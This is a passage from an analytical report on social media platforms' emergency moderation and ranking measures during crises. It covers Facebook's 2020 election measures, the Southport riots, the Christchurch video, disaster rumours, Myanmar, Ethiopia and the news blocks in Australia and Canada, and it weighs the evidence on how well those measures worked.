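Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 break-the-glass measures for the election, by the January 6th Committee's count. Much of the worry was about groups. In August 2020 staff warned that "harmful civic groups grow faster than our integrity systems can handle". Facebook's own rules barred it from recommending about 70% of the 100 largest civic groups because of their content. The classifiers also struggled to label groups in their first two or three weeks, when groups grow fastest. From 4 October Facebook therefore stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old. Because Facebook knew each group's age exactly, it could apply this rule without relying on the classifiers.

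Another measure dealt with classifiers' low precision by making the penalty proportional to their confidence. A post judged 40% likely to break the rules lost 40% of its score. An employee called this "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence". Mark Zuckerberg limited its strength in April 2020 out of concern for MSI, and later allowed it at full strength only as an emergency measure.

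The day after the 3 November election, a group called Stop the Steal appeared, built on the false claim that Donald Trump's opponents were stealing the result. It had 361,292 members when Facebook removed it on 5 November, after less than a day. Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* that the group grew without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms. Its members had invited other people. Facebook had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day and lowered the cap to 30 after the election, but organizers used several accounts. In the movement's groups, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations.

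Zuckerberg approved more measures on 5 November. Two days later, Facebook raised the weight of "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for publishers. Zuckerberg had delayed the change in October because he did not want to alter people's news just before the vote. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that large mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent."

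The committee's staff published dates for some of the measures:

| Measure | First on | Off | Back on | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations of groups under 21 days old | 4 Oct | Never | – | – |
| Slowing links to new or unknown websites | 9 Oct | 10 Dec | No relaunch listed | – |
| No recommendations of civic groups | 20 Oct | Never | – | – |
| No feed boost for posts from groups that Facebook would not recommend | 20 Oct | 7 Dec | After the riot | 5 Apr |
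| Freezing comments in groups with much hate or incitement | Late Oct | 1 Dec | After the riot | 29 Jan |
| Demoting likely incitement in proportion to confidence | 26 Oct | 3 Dec | 6 or 7 Jan | 25 or 29 Jan |
| Demoting posts that match keywords for false claims | 5 Nov | 30 Nov | 6 Jan, for new claims | 30 Jan |
| Demoting people who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 Nov | 3 Dec | 14 Jan | 29 Jan |
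| Boosting high-quality news and demoting low-quality news | 7 Nov | 10 Dec | 13 Jan | 16 Feb |

While these measures were running, Facebook was also deciding how strong a permanent demotion should be. Roose and colleagues described the experiments from internal summaries. The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate bad. That worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in the feed, but visits didn't fall, and managers approved the weaker version. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But staff wrote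 in the summary that the drop in visits "motivated us to try a different approach".

By early December, Facebook's measures of violence and incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and the company set 8 December as the target for ending the emergency measures. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked it to keep them until the Georgia runoff on 5 January. Facebook's leaders thought the measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm its usual processes, and that a state election didn't qualify. On 2 December Rosen announced that Facebook would split the civic integrity team up among other teams. Staff also mistakenly switched off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments in hateful groups. The company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and fixing it wasn't "worth the risk".

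By the committee staff's count, Facebook rolled back at least 34 of the 63 measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* gives a lower figure of up to 22, based on an internal spreadsheet about the response to the riot. That spreadsheet probably covered only some of the 63 measures, so both counts could be right. The committee's staff say Facebook lifted the cap on invitations on 16 December, but Michigan Public reported that it stayed in place.

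Rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 6 January 2021. Facebook's managers approved additional measures at emergency meetings later that day, including limits on certain fast-spreading videos and the demotion of posts that incite violence, according to *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021). Engineers also froze comments in groups with a record of hate speech. The company labelled the United States a "Temporary High Risk Location", which let moderators act more assertively. That evening it suspended Trump for 24 hours. By then, users were reporting posts for incitement at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*.

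Facebook took up to eight days to restore other measures. It restored the news-quality boost on 13 January and the demotion of repeat offenders on 14 January. On 11 January it began removing posts containing the phrase "Stop the Steal", and it put 8,500 users into a read-only mode in which they could not create groups, events or live videos.

In February the company's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. Facebook ended the cap on invitations but decided to keep it available for emergencies. An internal assessment had found that the cap clearly hurt growth, and had found only anecdotal evidence of a benefit. The bans on recommending new groups and civic groups became permanent.

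### The company's defence

Shortly before Haugen appeared on American television in autumn 2021, Facebook sent staff a memo titled *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It described the measures as "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. Its example was a limit on live videos that Facebook's software flagged as possibly about the election, which also affected many ordinary videos, including some unrelated to the election. The company gave no count, but the precision figures above make the claim credible. Facebook also told the committee that it had knowingly accepted a high risk of such errors for a limited time.

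Rosen also said publicly that Facebook had kept many measures on through Inauguration Day on 20 January, and had turned others off gradually as warning signals such as spikes in user reports subsided. Rosen wrote that it was "absurd" to blame the riot on how the company had handled one item in a much longer plan. The dates in the table are consistent with this account. Several measures ran for a month or two, and two never ended. But several of those aimed at incitement and misinformation were off for about a month before the riot.

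Whether that was a mistake depends partly on what Facebook could have known. Trump's supporters began to focus on 6 January only after his tweet of 19 December, when most of the rollbacks in the table had already happened. So it takes some hindsight to fault the decisions of early December. It is harder to excuse the eighteen days after the tweet, when the table shows no measure being restored. Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, told the committee that the "really concerning" signals came immediately after 1 January. He asked for a crisis centre the day before the riot.

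The signals were also poor. In the autumn, the manager responsible for abusive groups had told colleagues that the most worrying groups produced very few user reports, probably because their members agreed with one another. A fall in reports could therefore mean that the danger had passed, or that people were discussing violence in groups where nobody objected. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, wanted a working group to study false claims about the election. By Chakrabarti's account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". This account comes from critical feedback on Rosen and is one side of a dispute. Still, Facebook acted against only 43 of the 321 Stop the Steal groups it reviewed in November, and it had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen.

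Facebook said that stricter controls before the riot wouldn't have helped. The best evidence for this is that the first Stop the Steal group gained its 361,000 members while many of the measures were on, including the ban on recommending new groups. Most of the measures in the table act on the feed or on recommendations, but this group grew by invitation. The internal assessment found that the cap on invitations had stopped 400 people in the group from sending more on 4 November and 250 the next day, which may have slowed its growth somewhat. These records can't show what would have happened in December if Facebook had left every measure on.

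The records also don't establish why managers held back. Haugen said that Facebook had put growth ahead of safety, and Zuckerberg's ruling on demotions in April 2020 fits that charge. But the committee's investigators wrote in Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation* that they had expected to find a profit motive in the election decisions and found little direct evidence of one. Resistance to proposals more often came from managers' fear of angering the political right. It seems that concern for engagement limited how strong the tools were and political concerns limited their use against Stop the Steal.

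### Comments under vaccine posts

Facebook's records on the pandemic show a problem in comments that ranking posts can't solve. In spring 2021, as COVID-19 vaccines became widely available, staff estimated in a memo that about 41% of comments on English-language posts about vaccines risked discouraging vaccination. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo, and Mother Jones' *Facebook's Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial* summarized its findings. Content that risked discouraging vaccination was twice as common in comments as in posts. A data scientist wrote that the company's ability to detect it in comments was "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". One viral post telling readers that they were part of an experiment stayed up because the software misidentified its language as Romanian.

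The 41% covers vaccine-hesitant comments, whether or not they were false. The D.C. Attorney General, who subpoenaed about twenty of Meta's internal studies, explained that this broader category could include a religious objection or a worry that the vaccines were new. Much of this content broke no rule. The figure also counts comments, so it doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds. Rosen responded publicly that summer that 85% of Facebook's US users had been vaccinated or wanted to be. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the 41% estimate, which was about what people were writing.

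The Attorney General also found that vaccine-hesitant comments were especially common under posts from health authorities. A platform that boosts a health agency's post therefore brings more readers to those comments too. In one segment of US users, posts from 111 accounts drew half of all views of vaccine-hesitant content. Facebook could have reviewed those accounts by hand, whereas its software couldn't reliably read the comments.

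### A fault in the demotion system

Most of these overrides depend on demotion, which failed intermittently for about five months. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) described an internal report on what engineers called a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021 they noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from repeat offenders, which the system should have demoted, were getting up to 30% more views worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

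The system also failed to demote probable nudity and violence. The fault was still there when Russia invaded Ukraine and Facebook promised to stop recommending Russian state media. That restriction relied on the same system, which failed to demote the state media too.

The internal report put as many as half of all feed views at potential risk from the fault, though the share that contained something harmful was presumably far smaller. Meta confirmed the fault and said that it had found inconsistencies on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in its internal measures. It also said that the fault didn't affect the deletion of posts that broke its rules. It later told TechHQ (2022) that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem. Meta's averages and the 30% are compatible, since a large increase for a few accounts can have little effect on a worldwide total.

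In October 2020, weeks before the election, Facebook staff reported another failure of this kind. Because of a technical error, groups had gone for months without penalties for incitement. After the error was corrected, Facebook penalized more than 10,000 groups and disabled over 500 of them. Cameron and colleagues also list an internal write-up of Facebook's failure to keep political groups out of its recommendations in the months before the election. The dates in the table therefore show when someone switched a measure on. To know whether the measure worked, engineers have to check what users were shown.

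## Case reports and official inquiries after disasters and attacks

Investigators outside the companies rarely see internal records like Facebook's. They work from posts, view counts, screenshots, police statements, court judgments and whatever companies agree to tell an inquiry. These sources are usually enough to establish the order of events, and often how a false claim reached people. They are poor evidence of what would have happened with a different feed, because each event happens only once. Campaigners also tend to pick the most alarming posts, while companies report how many posts they removed but seldom how many they missed.

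### Southport, 2024

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, posts on X falsely named the attacker as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Rudakubana was born in Britain. The police could say little, because the law restricts naming a suspect under 18 and publishing details that might prejudice a trial. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later found that this official silence had left room for false claims to spread.

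A second group of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, investigated the platforms. Most of the dates below come from its report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The time of the TikTok screenshot comes from *From rumours to riots*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies extremism.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, late morning | The attack |
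| 29 July, afternoon | Posts on X spread the false name |
| 30 July | Police say the name is wrong; rioters attack a mosque in Southport that evening |
| About nine hours after the police denial | TikTok still suggests the false name to people searching for "Southport" |
| 1 August | The suspect's real name becomes public |
| 5 August | Meta activates its crisis protocol |

The false name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and in TikTok's "Others searched for" suggestions. These features generally respond to how often people mention or search for a phrase, so someone who posts that a name is false, or searches for it to check, helps keep it on the list.

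TikTok told the committee that it had removed the name from its suggestions on the evening it appeared, and from search results the next day. ISD's screenshot is consistent with this if the suggestion first appeared after the police denial, but that would mean TikTok's software began recommending a name the police had already said was wrong. TikTok said it would have liked to act faster but had concentrated on moderating videos. Blocking one phrase from a list of suggestions is among the least disruptive overrides available, since it removes no one's post, and by then moderators didn't have to guess whether the name was correct.

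Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation, told the committee that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so a single user can account for dozens. Posts with the false name were seen about 420,000 times across social media. The wider claim that the attacker was a Muslim or a migrant therefore had roughly 370 times as many impressions as the name, and removing the name everywhere would have left nearly all of it in place. The committee also quotes a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the name. That figure is of little use because it adds up the followers of every account that used the name and comes to about 25 times the British population.

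### What the inquiries concluded

In a letter to the government that October, Dawes (2024), the chief executive of Ofcom, found a "clear connection" between online activity and the violence. Calls for a demonstration at a mosque circulated in private groups within two hours of a vigil for the victims. Most companies acted quickly, Dawes wrote, but their responses were uneven, and on some platforms false claims about the attacker's identity were still spreading three days later. Ofcom received its information in confidence, so the letter doesn't name the platforms that did badly.

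Meta told the MPs that it had removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and 12,000 for hate speech. TikTok said it had more than 100 people working around the clock, X said it had acted on "tens of thousands" of items, and YouTube said it had removed three channels. These numbers cannot show whether the response was adequate, because nobody has published how many harmful posts there were or how many people saw them before they were removed. The dates are more useful. Meta activated its protocol a week after the attack and six days after the first riot. X and TikTok did not say when they activated theirs.

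The MPs concluded that recommendation algorithms had "played a key part" in driving the unrest. Some of their witnesses were more cautious. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants said that X was the message carrier, and asked whether anyone would have blamed pigeons when they carried the messages. The comparison understates the role of ranking, because ranking algorithms select which posts reach a large audience, while pigeons don't select the messages they carry. But Muthiah's broader point, that the hostility existed before the posts, is hard to dispute. Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, told Full Fact (2024) that misinformation had mattered as one factor in a complicated set of causes.

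Amnesty International's *UK* (2025) makes the strongest case against ranking. Amnesty examined X's 2023 code and found that, apart from separate filters for rule-breaking material, nothing in it assessed whether a post might cause harm. The scoring gave its largest weight, 75, to a reply that the author would then answer, as happens in an argument. Amnesty also analysed 292 posts and reposts from the account of Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist with about 900,000 followers at the time. About 15% of them had passed a million views by 8 August. Lucy Connolly had fewer than 9,000 followers, but her post calling for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers received 310,000 views. X decided that the post broke no rule, and a court later sentenced Connolly to 31 months in prison.

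Amnesty's evidence supports a weaker claim than its conclusion that X's design played a central role. A post can reach beyond its author's followers because the algorithm recommends it, because users reshare it, or because more people are checking X during a riot. Amnesty concedes that resharing and increased use may have contributed, and that nobody can reconstruct from the public code how X ranked posts that week. X could settle much of this from its own logs. Amnesty asked X whether it had reduced the visibility of the false name or made it harder to share, but X didn't reply.

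Demoting posts would not have affected all the activity that mattered, because closed Telegram groups have no ranked feed to adjust. A research project at the London School of Economics (LSE) distinguished X, where the false story spread, from Telegram, where rioters coordinated. Similarly, Facebook's records show that the first Stop the Steal group grew by invitation while recommendations of new groups were switched off.

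MPs and ministers also disagreed about whether the Online Safety Act, which was not yet fully in force, would have helped. The committee found that it would have made little difference, because it covers illegal posts and a false statement about someone's immigration status is usually legal. Baroness Jones, the minister responsible, said it would have made a "real" and "material" difference by letting Ofcom insist on the removal of illegal posts. Both can be right, since Connolly's post was illegal and most of the posts behind the 155 million impressions probably weren't. The committee wanted platforms to demote claims that fact-checkers had found false, with stricter measures in a crisis. By May 2026 the MPs were renewing their calls for reform and the government was resisting, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

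### Reviewers who arrived late

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body the company set up to make binding decisions on its moderation, took up three Facebook posts from the riots. One urged people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. The other two used what looked like AI-generated pictures, one of a giant in a Union Jack shirt chasing Muslim men and one of Muslim men chasing a crying toddler. Users had reported all three posts, but Meta's automated systems left them up and no human reviewer looked at them.

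Meta removed the first post after the Board selected the case, and defended leaving the other two up. In April 2025 the Board ruled that all three should have come down and criticized Meta for activating its crisis measures too slowly. The pictures are the more instructive part of the case, because software that searches for threatening words finds little in them. The ruling came almost nine months after the riots, and a body like this can correct the rules only for later emergencies.

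X relied partly on Community Notes, which appear on a post only after contributors who usually disagree have rated the note helpful. This requirement guards against partisan notes but takes time to meet. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, looked at 1,060 posts from five accounts that had published harmful or misleading claims during the riots, and the committee reported that 0.1% of them, or about one post, displayed a note. Not all 1,060 needed one, so the failure rate is lower than 99.9%, though surely still high. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 in favour of a similar system. In March 2026 the Oversight Board gave its opinion on extending that system to other countries, and the speed of notes in a crisis was among the issues it considered.

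### Liverpool and Belfast

Two later events suggest roughly what might have happened otherwise. In May 2025 a driver hit people in a crowd at a football parade in Liverpool. Merseyside Police, which had also handled the Southport attack, quickly described the suspect as a white British man. Researchers quoted in News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* credited the quick and coordinated response with limiting false claims. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that the police had the best emergency measure available. But false claims may also have been limited because the facts about the suspect gave anti-migrant accounts nothing to use.

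The suspect in a knife attack in Belfast on 8 June 2026 was a Sudanese man, and a video of the attack spread widely. Rioters burned homes and vehicles, and at least 12 police officers were hurt. A killing in Southampton, in which the suspect was of Indian origin, also led to a riot that month. Neither riot depended on a false name. The rumour may still be to blame for Southport, but these cases suggest that an override aimed only at false claims would leave much of the danger in place, because a true report about one suspect can also lead people to attack strangers.

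The Guardian analysed 8,672 accounts on X whose posts about the two riots had each passed 1,000 views. 王 (2026) summarized the results for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英媒：X平台成极右翼制造舆论对立的武器*. About 45% of the accounts were in Britain and 17% in the United States, but American accounts wrote seven of the 12 most-viewed posts. One was by Elon Musk, X's owner, and had more than 28 million views. ISD's *Posts to protests* similarly found that five of the ten most-liked posts linking the attacks to "remigration" (the mass removal of migrants) came from outside Britain. Feeds that gave more weight to local accounts might have helped, though samples of 12 and ten posts are very small.

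CCDH went further and called Musk "instrumental" in spreading anti-migrant narratives, as reported in TheJournal.ie's *Researchers say Elon Musk 'instrumental' in amplifying anti-migrant narratives* (2026). The group also counted violent replies to three accounts in the two days after the Belfast attack. The Independent's *Elon Musk accused of amplifying anti-migrant content* lists 2,685 such replies to Robinson, 1,008 to the politician Rupert Lowe and 239 to Musk. CCDH chose those accounts because it considered them part of the problem. It is hard to know how unusual the numbers are without the same count for a newspaper's account or a mainstream politician's. Musk, whom CCDH criticized most, received far fewer violent replies than the other two.

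Ofcom's new crisis measures were not yet in force when the Belfast riots began. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026), Ofcom asked platforms to follow them anyway. It had started work on the measures in response to Southport on 23 October 2024 and had taken almost 20 months to write them.

### Christchurch, 2019

In the Southport case, the difficulty was that people could endlessly reword a claim. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019, platforms knew exactly what they wanted to remove but couldn't keep up.

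The gunman, who killed 51 people, broadcast the first 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. According to the account Rosen published for Facebook the following week, fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began, or 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook had a faster review process for reports of possible suicide, but the user who reported the video chose another category, so the report went through a slower process. Facebook's software also failed to detect the attack, partly because it had few similar videos to learn from and because many harmless videos, such as video game footage, looked similar.

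By the time the New Zealand police contacted Facebook, about 4,000 people had seen the video, and someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, a lightly moderated message board. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000, or one in five, got onto the site first. Platforms find copies by computing a digital fingerprint of a video and comparing it with every new upload. Users evaded this check by cropping the picture, adding a logo or filming a screen, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some of these users wanted to spread the killer's message, while others were probably sharing news or their own horror.

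YouTube had the same problem. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Washington Post that copies had at times arrived as fast as one per second. YouTube normally had people check many of the videos its software flagged, but that night it suspended this step so that flagged videos came down at once. It also switched off the option to search for the most recent uploads, which people were using to find new copies before the software did.

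When YouTube skipped human review, it removed some legitimate news reports along with the copies, and their publishers had to appeal. YouTube had expected these errors and accepted them. The search restriction removed no videos, but it made all new uploads, including useful ones, somewhat harder to find until YouTube switched it off. YouTube took both measures hours after the attack, when the video was already on many other sites. Mohan explained why YouTube acted, but the company published no figures for how many views either measure prevented or how many wrong removals it caused.

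A faster response would have helped only up to a point. In May 2022 a gunman in Buffalo, New York, used Twitch, a live-video site, to broadcast a racist attack. Twitch said it cut the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began. That was about as well as any platform could have done with the original, but most viewers watched copies, one of which received more than three million views on another site.

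### Hurricanes, floods and wildfires

Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in late September 2024. By 7 October, ISD had found 33 posts on X containing claims that American officials had rebutted. Together, the posts had more than 160 million views. One popular claim was that survivors would receive only $750 from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), but that was a first payment for urgent needs such as food, and survivors could apply for more.

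A rumour like this can cost people money if it persuades them not to apply. After the 2023 wildfires in Maui, Hawaii, accounts claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who asked for help. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) describes how this revived memories of colonization among Indigenous residents. Other posts blamed the fires on a government laser weapon. That story was more spectacular, but the one about homes probably did more harm, because it concerned a decision survivors had to make that month. View counts don't measure that difference in harm, and nobody seems to have measured how many people stayed away from FEMA.

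The harm was easier to see in North Carolina, where FEMA paused some of its door-to-door work in October 2024 after reports of threats against its staff, and police arrested an armed man. The sequence of events is clear, although false posts were only one source of hostility to the agency. FEMA responded mainly with a web page rebutting rumours, which did not change the order of posts in people's feeds.

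CCDH compared the reach of false claims with that of official information during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. It reported that posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones had received 408 million views on X, more than FEMA, the Los Angeles Times and other major agencies and outlets combined. Some of this gap has nothing to do with ranking. Jones posts constantly to a national audience, whereas an evacuation notice for one district can reach everyone it needs to with 50,000 views. A better comparison would count how many residents of the district saw the notice in time, which only the platform could calculate.

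The blue tick was one of the signals that failed in these cases. It once meant that Twitter had confirmed an account's owner, but now it mostly shows that the owner pays for a subscription. In CCDH's sample of popular misleading posts about extreme weather, 88% of those on X came from accounts with a tick. This shows that a tick no longer helps readers tell an emergency agency from an impostor. Subscribers aren't necessarily less truthful, though, because X boosts their posts, so ticks are probably common among popular accurate posts too.

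Some users also earn money from the attention their posts get. X shares revenue with eligible creators, at first based on the advertisements shown among replies and since late 2024 based on engagement from paying subscribers. Under either rule, a false claim about a flood pays as well as a true one with the same audience. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reports that CCDH considered it highly likely that six accounts prominent in the Southport riots were earning from this scheme, though CCDH had no payment records. CCDH had also estimated that posts by several right-wing figures could have brought X £27,976 a day in advertising after the Southport attack. X, Meta and TikTok all denied profiting from the riots. If the estimate is right, the sum is trivial for a company of X's size. The incentive for individual creators probably matters more, since a few hundred pounds is a good reward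 for one invented story.

Some false posts in a disaster are hopeful rather than hostile. After floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, a story spread that rescuers had found two girls alive in a tree. A local news site, the Kerr County Lead, published it and then had to retract it. Readers had good reason to like and share the story, as with the invented report of an arrest in the earlier worked example. A system that demoted angry or divisive material would not have demoted it.

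### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

Officials were trying to correct false claims in the British and American cases, but in Myanmar and Ethiopia some of the most dangerous posts came from the authorities.

In July 2014, three years before the worst violence in Myanmar, a viral Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men of rape. Deadly riots followed in Mandalay, and the government temporarily blocked Facebook. At the time, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin. Activists repeatedly travelled to Facebook's headquarters in California to warn that worse violence could follow. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. On 1 September the head of the army, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote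 on Facebook that the country "has no Rohingya race". Facebook banned him in 2018.

Ranking posts by engagement can defeat a well-meant remedy for hate speech. Facebook supported a local peace campaign called Panzagar ("flower speech") by releasing stickers that users could place under hateful posts. Activists noticed that the posts then seemed to spread further. One activist told Amnesty that the ranking counted each sticker as another sign that people were enjoying the post. No measurement supports this observation, but it fits the way Facebook's ranking worked. The company could have avoided the problem by giving those stickers a weight of zero.

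United Nations investigators called the role of social media in the atrocities "significant", but asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Amnesty drew on the events in Myanmar and Facebook's leaked records to conclude that the company's algorithms had "substantially contributed" to the harm. The leaked records show that staff knew from 2016 or earlier that recommendations could feed extremism. But many of the records concern other countries or later years, and Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking metric only after the violence of August 2017. For Myanmar, the evidence that Facebook had too few moderators and ignored warnings is stronger than the evidence that its ranking contributed to the harm.

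Meta acknowledged in 2018 that it hadn't been "doing enough" to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. It told Amnesty that it had invested significantly in Myanmar since 2017, and that lawsuits prevented it from discussing the earlier period.

By the time war broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, Facebook knew much more about such risks, and its staff had already demoted deep reshares in the country. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes the killing of Abrham Meareg's father, a Tigrayan professor. Facebook posts had targeted him, giving his name, photograph and workplace, and Abrham reported them repeatedly. Attackers killed his father outside the family home on 3 November 2021, a few weeks after the posts appeared. The order of events is well documented, and the posts plausibly helped the killers identify him. Amnesty can't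 show how many people saw the posts because of ranking, or whether the killers saw them.

In a 2021 internal assessment, Facebook rated the danger of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and its own capacity to deal with violent posts there as zero out of three. Amnesty reported that the company could moderate four of the country's 85 languages. Those four included Amharic and Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak, so the gap was smaller than it sounds. But even a moderator who knows the language can miss a local insult or a veiled threat, as a member of one of Meta's Ethiopian partner organizations complained.

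In July 2021 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that users shared more than 8,000 times. The post was still online in October 2023. Boosting official sources, a sensible step in a flood, would have helped such a post spread. A platform that plans to use this measure has to decide in advance which authorities qualify and when a government stops qualifying.

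A UN-appointed commission concluded that hate speech, particularly online, had "stoked community tensions" in Ethiopia, and found indications that Facebook had responded too slowly. Like the Myanmar investigators, it recommended further study of how much the posts had contributed to violence. The Oversight Board had asked Meta for a similar assessment, and Meta replied in January 2022 that it would "assess the feasibility". By October 2023, Amnesty had found no sign of an assessment. Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the findings about Ethiopia and would not comment further because of a lawsuit in Kenya. Lawsuits may produce better evidence than either side has published, since a court can order a company to disclose its records.

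### News blocks in Australia and Canada

The failures so far mostly involved platforms doing too little, but in Australia Facebook blocked too much. On 18 February 2021 it blocked news there in protest at a proposed law that would have made it pay publishers. The block also blanked pages belonging to the Bureau of Meteorology, several state health departments and Western Australia's fire and emergency service, days before the country's first COVID-19 vaccinations. Facebook restored most of the official pages within about a day, and restored news the following week after the government agreed to amend the law.

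Facebook called the blocking of government pages a mistake and said that the bill defined news too vaguely. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on whistleblowers' documents, that Facebook already had a list of news publishers but had instead used a new classifier. The classifier treated a whole website as news if at least 60% of its content shared on Facebook looked like news. A weather bureau that posts storm warnings could easily meet that threshold. The whistleblowers believed that Facebook had overblocked on purpose to pressure Parliament. The company replied that the documents showed it had intended to exempt government pages and had failed for technical reasons. The use of such a crude classifier is consistent with both explanations. In either case, a list of protected emergency and health pages, checked before the launch, would have prevented most of the damage.

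Meta did better on this point in Canada, where it didn't block official pages when it began blocking news in August 2023 in response to a similar law. On 16 August, the authorities ordered the roughly 20,000 residents of Yellowknife to leave as a wildfire approached. Evacuees could see government notices on Facebook, but they couldn't share links to local reporting on which roads were open. Some posted screenshots instead, which evaded the block, but readers couldn't tell from them whether the story had since changed.

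Canadian ministers asked Meta to lift its block on news during the fires, and it refused. Meta said that more than 45,000 people had used its Safety Check feature to mark themselves safe, and that its crisis pages for Yellowknife and Kelowna, another threatened city, had received about 300,000 visits. This heavy use of Facebook in the emergency also supports the ministers' argument that local news should have been available there. No inquiry has shown that the block injured anyone or delayed an evacuation. Radio, news websites and official alerts still worked, and almost everyone in Yellowknife got out safely.

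## Before-and-after measurements on live platforms

### Facebook during the 2020 election

The most detailed measurement of emergency overrides on a live platform covers Facebook around the 2020 US election. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied about 1 billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, so the team could use internal records of whose copy of a post each person had reshared. They used these records to rebuild each post's cascade, meaning the post and all its reshares.

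To protect privacy, the team examined individual cascades only if they had at least 100 reshares. These 12.1 million made up 1.2% of all cascades but received more than half of the views. About 114,000 of them counted as misinformation because Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated the post, or a matching one, as false.

The academics asked Meta for details of its emergency measures but didn't get them, so they used public sources to divide the seven months into periods of weaker and stronger measures. The table gives the average number of reshares per large cascade.

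| Period | Emergency measures | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October | Weaker | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Stronger | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | Weaker | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 2021 | Stronger | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When Facebook introduced the measures, the average misinformation cascade shrank by 36%, compared with 8% for political posts and 2% for all posts. When it relaxed them in December, misinformation cascades grew by 16% while political ones shrank by 14%. In January misinformation cascades shrank again while political ones grew. These later changes are smaller but more informative, because a general rise or fall in people's interest in politics wouldn't move the two in opposite directions.

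These averages probably understate the effect of the measures. If a cascade would have reached 150 reshares but a measure stops it at 80, the cascade drops out of the data instead of lowering the average.

The number of large cascades changed much more than their size. Between 1 July and 1 December, it fell by about 30% for all posts, 70% for political posts and 90% for misinformation. Something other than the emergency measures must have caused the summer part of the misinformation decline, because the fall was already under way in July and the first measure in the dates published by the January 6th Committee's staff began on 4 October. The earlier decline also weakens the comparison between 770 and 495, because a steady downward trend makes any later period look better than an earlier one.

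González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook was tightening its moderation generally as the election approached, because misinformation declined at a time when people normally share more political material. Facebook had a record of unexplained changes that year. *Investigating Facebook's policies to tackle misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Thero and Vincent, 2020) tracked accounts that had shared false scientific claims. Most of these accounts' reach grew from March, then dropped suddenly around 9 June, while the reach of mainstream news accounts stayed level. Facebook gave no public explanation. But the pre-election decline could also have come partly from the fact-checkers, because if they rated fewer posts, fewer would count as misinformation.

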